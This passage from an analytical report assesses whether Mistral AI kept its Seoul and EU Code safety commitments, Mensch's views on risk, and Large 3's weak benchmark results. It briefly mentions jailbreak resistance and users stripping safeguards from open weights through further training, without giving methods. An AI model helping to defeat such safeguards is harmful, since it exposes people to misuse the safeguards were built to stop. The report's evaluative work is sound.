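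Large 3 came out too late for that grace period, but it has a permissive open licence. If the model is below the threshold, the licence probably exempts Mistral from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office. If it is above, Mistral must give the office a safety framework and a report on the model. The company may already have written much of what it promised at Seoul and sent it to a regulator that keeps such documents private. If Mistral published a version without the sensitive parts, the public would finally have a framework.

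An outsider could ask Mistral whether it has notified the Commission of any systemic-risk model. If Mistral says yes, the stricter duties apply, though it may not have met them. If it says no, that would explain why it hadn't sent a framework to the AI Office, but it wouldn't excuse the absence of the framework it pledged at Seoul.

### The two kept promises

The evidence for the feedback option comes from a document on another subject. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes terms that let Mistral train on data from users who give feedback in Le Chat, its chatbot, or whose data its automated moderation flags. These terms would make little sense if users couldn't give feedback. The wider promise to combat abusive material is much harder to judge because outsiders can't see what Mistral catches or how it responds.

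Mistral has also acted on its founding aim by releasing Large 3's full weights. This is a promise about access, and keeping it makes both legitimate use and misuse easier. It still belongs on the list, because a list of only safety promises would leave out one of the reasons people choose Mistral.

### Why Mistral doubts the danger

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has rejected some of the assumptions behind severe-risk policies. He told The New York Times in 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at most tasks, was about "creating God". He saw the influence of American AI companies on other cultures as a more immediate threat. In 2025 he told The Times of London that people no longer using their own skills was a bigger worry than AI outsmarting them.

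Mistral's case for open models follows from this. If the main danger is a few American companies controlling AI, then giving everyone else a model they can run themselves is a kind of safety measure. Open models also suit customers who can't send data abroad. Singapore's armed forces, for example, have worked with Mistral on systems that run on their own premises without an internet connection. In its April 2026 playbook for European AI, Mistral asks governments to simplify regulation "without sacrificing values", drawing on its own experience of bureaucracy as a start-up.

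The company also thinks that responsibility should lie with whoever uses a model. Defence makes up 10–15% of its revenue, and Mensch has said of military customers that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". This is reasonable when the customer is a bank or a ministry that can test the model and answer for the results. It works badly for open weights, because the deployer most likely to cause serious harm has no intention of being responsible.

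Doubt about severe risks is also a poor reason not to publish tests. A lab that expects its model to be bad at designing pathogens has little to lose by checking, and a low score on a careful test would support its argument better than an interview does. Mistral also signed the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for companies that consider the risks unlikely.

Some of Mistral's safety work is easy to see. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) describes an open-weight model that checks text and images against rules a developer writes in plain language. Mistral released it on 5 August, two months after the index's cutoff. Shieldstral could help honest deployers a good deal, but a criminal running Large 3 at home would not install it.

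More testing may have taken place out of public view. Mistral's agreement with the French armed forces in January 2026 provided a basis for testing, and large customers often demand confidential security documents. France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, could also have examined a model without announcing it. The armed forces, large customers and INESIA are all worth asking, but none of this is evidence that anyone tested for severe risks.

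### How bad are the benchmark scores?

Mistral never promised a particular benchmark score, so its poor results don't break any of the ten claims. They do show how much its models depend on someone else's safeguards. Large 3 refused 40% of the requests in AIR-Bench, all of which a model should refuse. The next-lowest model in the index refused 77%. Large 3 also had the lowest score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It scored 0.47 on HarmBench, compared with 0.68 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

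One of the index's averages is less fair to Mistral. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark combines five tests, and Large 3 came last of eight models with 0.67. Its worst result was 0.14 on BBQ, a test of social bias that offers three answers to each question, so random guessing would score about 0.33. A score well below that suggests the model often gave its answers in a form the scoring software didn't accept, though real bias could also lower the score.

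Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on the same test, but its published average of 0.87 matches the mean of its other four tests. Averaging only those four tests for every model would raise Large 3 to about 0.80, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 at about 0.77. Mistral's safeguards would still look weak because of the AIR-Bench and HarmBench results, but Mistral would no longer be last on HELM Safety.

The index may score open models somewhat lower, since one indicator is whether users can remove a model's safeguards through further training. But Z.ai also publishes the weights of its best models and scored 0.88, so openness can't explain most of the gap between its score and Mistral's.

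### Where a quick judgement goes wrong

The five "Not Mentioned" entries in a row mean that Mistral had published no tests for dangerous capabilities for Large 3 by June 2026, not that it doesn't run them. Failure to publish counts as a breach only for the framework and the public account of Mistral's work, because Mistral had promised to publish those.

A signature is just as easy to misread. The institute's sheets mark Mistral as "Signed" for both Seoul and the EU Code, and companies without a framework of their own got a little credit for signing such commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". Mistral promised a framework when it signed at Seoul, then broke that promise. DeepSeek has no framework either, but it didn't break the Seoul promise because it never signed. Ranking labs by how many promises they broke would reward DeepSeek for promising less.

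The overall grade also doesn't show what Mistral has done. The index lists no progress highlights for the company, although it has released its largest model for anyone to use and signed the whole EU Code. Meta declined to sign the Code and scored 1.32, four times Mistral's score. Meta may well deserve the higher grade, since it has published a framework and extensive tests. But the ranking would mislead someone who wants to know which lab accepted the Code.
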